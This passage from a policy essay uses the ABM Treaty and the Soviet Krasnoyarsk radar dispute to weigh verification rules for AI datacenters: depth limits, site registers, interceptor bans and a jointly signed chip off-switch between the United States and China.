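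That last promise was the hardest to check. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a newspaper clipping in the CIA's files, quotes Robert Jastrow, a space scientist and prominent supporter of American missile defenses, complaining that the Soviet Union had tested anti-aircraft missiles at about 100,000 feet. "No airplane flies at 100,000 feet, but missiles do," he said. But a test at that height did not prove that the weapon could stop a long-range missile. American satellites and radars could follow the test, but the two governments could still disagree about what it meant.

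Each country relied on its own satellites and other sensors to check the rest. Both promised not to interfere with these sensors or hide anything from them. A joint commission met to discuss doubtful cases. Either country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors, and such radars take years to build, so they would be the slowest part of a nationwide defense to complete. According to Asia Times, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, in mid-1983. It faced northeast across Soviet territory, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* put the border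 in that direction almost 3,000 miles away.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, a purpose exempted by a statement agreed alongside the treaty. They also accused the United States of violating the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and England. Over the next few years they offered to let international staff run the station, to invite American experts, and to dismantle it if the United States promised not to leave the treaty for a fixed period, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), an arms control blog, and the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. American officials replied that the radar's location alone was a violation.

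In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Krasnoyarsk station was an early-warning radar after all, built there for convenience and to save money. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* had earlier explained that a legal site with the same view would have been in the far northeast of Siberia, where the climate would have made construction and upkeep very hard. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that a month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty. Demolition began in 1990.

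Satellites had found the violation during construction, but settling it took another six years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave way because the radar was blocking a new treaty he wanted on long-range weapons. Planners had cut a corner, and the most alarming explanation, a secret plan for a nationwide defense, was wrong. A government watching a rival's datacenter tunnel might also wrongly assume the worst, with the added pressure of thinking that it had only a few years to attack.

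The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice, and within days broke ground on a missile defense site in Alaska that the treaty had forbidden, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. President George W. Bush wanted protection from countries such as North Korea and Iran, and the treaty was not written with them in mind. An agreement on datacenters would face this problem from the start, because Iran has already attacked some. If the rules did not allow a good defense against third countries, the first government attacked by one would have a strong reason to leave.

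### Datacenter versions of the treaty's clauses

The treaty worked best where it limited things that satellites could count, and several kinds of datacenter protection are also visible from above.

| Treaty rule | Possible datacenter rule | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Radars only on the border, facing outward | No more than a few meters of cover over the chips | Measure open pits and watch for tunneling |
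| No mobile interceptors | No missile interceptors near a declared site | Watch by satellite, though batteries can move in quickly |
| One defended area | A maximum number of sites for frontier training | Count large sites and inspect the links between them |
| No upgrading of other weapons | No large power or cooling supply to existing tunnels | Look for substations, coolers and heat |
| No hiding from satellites | A shared list of sites | Compare the list with satellite images, then inspect |

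A limit on depth looks the most practical. A limit of, say, 5 meters of cover would allow protection against drones and truck bombs but forbid the deep tunnels that matter for mutual vulnerability between the United States and China. Builders would have to dig an open pit first, and analysts can estimate a pit's depth from shadows in satellite images. Old mines are harder to rule out because the digging is already done, so a rival would have to watch them for new cooling equipment and power lines.

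The Krasnoyarsk dispute also shows how much of a forbidden bunker its owner would have to destroy. In a memo, the State Department insisted that the radar lose its ability to give early warning and that the Soviet Union again need as long to build a new one as it had before. If a country dug 10 kilometers of tunnel and then agreed to remove the chips, it could put them back within months, so it would have to fill in the tunnels to restore the original delay.

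Limits on interceptors would be harder to apply. Patriot launchers ride on trucks, so an owner could leave a site undefended for years and bring in batteries during a crisis, when the move would most alarm a rival. Air defenses also protect whatever else is nearby. If an agreement banned missile interceptors within 50 kilometers of a declared site, each zone would cover about 7,900 square kilometers, and zones around the 15 sites that Epoch AI tracks in Texas could cover up to a sixth of the state. One of those sites is in Abilene, which also has an Air Force base for long-range bombers. A ban could work for isolated campuses, which is another argument for remote siting, but no government would leave its air bases or capital undefended to keep a nearby datacenter exposed.

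A cap on the number of training sites would forbid dispersal, but it would go against the interests of companies that spread out to find electricity. It would also be hard to verify, because satellite images can't show which sites are working together. Inspectors could check whether the links between sites were too slow for ordinary training, but low-communication methods could get around that test.

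Better algorithms would undermine any rule based on site size. A commenter on Delaney's essay noted that if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM has no obvious way to stop improvements in algorithms and chips. An agreement would have to lower its size limit almost every year, and more and more sites would be small enough to escape it.

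A shared list of sites could start with national registers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that American companies tell their government about large datacenters, frontier training runs and big jobs that foreign customers run on their machines. Two governments with such registers could exchange parts of them. Listing a site would reveal little that a rival couldn't already see. To confirm that chips stay where the list says, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering and chips that work out their own location from the time signals take to arrive. The location method is accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometers, so it could detect a chip that had left the country but not one moved to a nearby tunnel.

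Hendrycks and colleagues would also let AI systems do some of the inspecting. A program would read a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden model, so no human inspector would learn any secrets. Arnold objects that such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Both governments would also have to trust the program and whoever trained it.

The treaty contains nothing closely comparable to a ceiling on cyber security. Satellites can't observe cyber security, and an owner could prove that its security was weak enough only by showing the rival how to get in, which would also help anyone who stole the evidence. Both governments could decide to stop at SL4, but neither could be sure that the other had.

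Six months' notice would suit some of these rules better than others. Deep tunnels take years to dig, so a rival would have plenty of warning if a country left the agreement to build them, but interceptors can be moved in days. And if fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a country could leave the agreement and build it before its rival had decided what to do.

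### A switch that both governments hold

Governments could avoid many of these limits if each could stop the other's project without touching the building. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make MAIM more stable, but do not describe one. They do describe a way to disable smuggled chips, in which each chip would shut itself down unless it periodically received a new digital signature from an authority.

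A joint version could require both governments to sign each chip's permission to run. Suppose each permission lasts 14 days and chips renew on different days. If either government stopped signing, half the chips would stop within a week and all of them within two. The shutdown would kill no one, and the chips would work again once the governments reached a settlement. Owners could then protect their sites against hackers, thieves and drones as thoroughly as they liked without taking away the rival's ability to stop the chips.

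In the earlier example, strong cyber security made missiles the rival's best choice, worth 15 units to it. If using the switch reduced the rival's payoff by 1 unit, the switch would be the better choice if it had more than a 32 percent chance of stopping the project. Even an unreliable switch could therefore keep a rival from using missiles immediately. But if the switch failed, the rival would know that the owner had tampered with it, and might then attack in earnest.

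For the two governments to trust such a switch, several things would have to be true.

The lock would have to cover nearly all the chips that matter. Chips already in use may not have one, though Hendrycks and colleagues think that updates to the software built into some of them could add similar functions. If a country's compute tripled every year and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would make up a third of the total after one year, 11 percent after two and 4 percent after three. Hidden chips are a worse problem. A country with the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips that hid 5 percent of them would be hiding 500,000, about two-thirds of the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta.

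The owner would also have to be unable to remove the lock. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such locks would not be perfectly secure, and they designed theirs to frustrate smugglers. But a government would have the chips in its own buildings for years, with its best engineers working on them. The United States and China also design their own chips, so each would have to let the other examine the designs and take finished chips apart. Sampling could help. If 1 percent of declared chips lacked a working lock, testing 300 chosen at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

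Each government would need to trust the other not to misuse the switch. At the start of a war over Taiwan, China could shut down American datacenters that run military or hospital systems, so Washington would insist on exempting them. The exemption could become a loophole, as the one for space-tracking radars did. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could allow some kinds of work and block others, so a switch might stop training but let finished models keep running. That would protect hospitals, but it would not stop the project Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, because in their example 10,000 copies of a finished model do AI research around the clock.

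Leaders hesitate to fire missiles because doing so could start a war. Using the switch is safer, so a country that was falling behind might stop signing whenever it wanted a concession. The agreement could discourage this by stopping both countries' chips whenever either refused to sign. The country that refused would then lose progress too, though the country with more compute would lose more.

The switch would also need protection from outsiders. A thief who copied one government's signing key could keep chips running against that government's wishes, and a hacker who blocked the signatures could stop them. Permissions that lasted longer would make a blocked signature less harmful but would slow a deliberate shutdown. Two weeks might be short enough if a dangerous project takes months, but if Abecassis is right that it could take days, even one week would be too long.

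Burial and missile defense would weaken the switch by removing the threat of attack that backs it. If the chips are in a surface building, an owner who breaks the locks has to expect an attack. An owner with chips under 80 meters of rock could break the locks and keep using them, and a rival that knew this would have little reason to rely on the switch. A joint switch could therefore replace a limit on cyber security, and it could make drone defenses and a few meters of concrete acceptable to both sides. It would not make deep tunnels acceptable unless both governments trusted the locks completely.

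Dispersal would make inspection harder. A lock inside a chip works the same way wherever the chip is, so it would stop a project spread over 23 sites as surely as one on a single campus, but inspectors would have more places to visit and more chips to track. The governments could instead put a jointly controlled breaker on each site's power supply, which would be easier to understand than a chip and would work regardless of who designed the chips. Breakers would suit a handful of gigawatt campuses with their own substations, but not hundreds of small datacenters on the ordinary grid, which are also the sites a country could most easily leave off the list.

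Delaney recommends verification research to both supporters and critics of MAIM, because it would let governments enforce a pause or a limit if they later wanted one. Locks and inspection methods take years to develop and test, and chips without them go into new datacenters every month.
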